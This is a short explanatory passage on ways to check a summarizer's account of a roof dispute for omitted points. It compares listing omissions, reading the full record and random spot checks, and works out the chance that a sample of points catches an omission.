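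A model could check the summary against a list of each side's points and print the missing ones underneath, so that readers could see what was left out. But the list of omissions would be incomplete, since the grader that used this procedure on medical notes failed to flag most of the notes that had omissions.

A list of omitted points could also create a new imbalance. If a summary of the roof dispute covers all the owner's points and two of the roofer's, the list contains six of the roofer's arguments and none of the owner's. A reader may conclude that the summary treated the roofer unfairly, although the six are minor points, such as his having satisfied customers. Briefly explaining each omission would help, but the summarizer's judgment of the merits would then affect the list as well as the summary.

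Reading the full record, ideally before the summary, is the most complete check, but it takes the time that the summary was meant to save. Checking a random sample of points is quicker. Suppose a summary omits three of the 11 points in the roof dispute, and the judge checks the summary for four points chosen at random from the two statements. The chance of finding at least one omission is 79%. If the only omission is the surveyor's finding about the seams, the chance falls to 36%. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find a summarizer that often leaves things out, but they give little protection to a party whose case depends on one argument.
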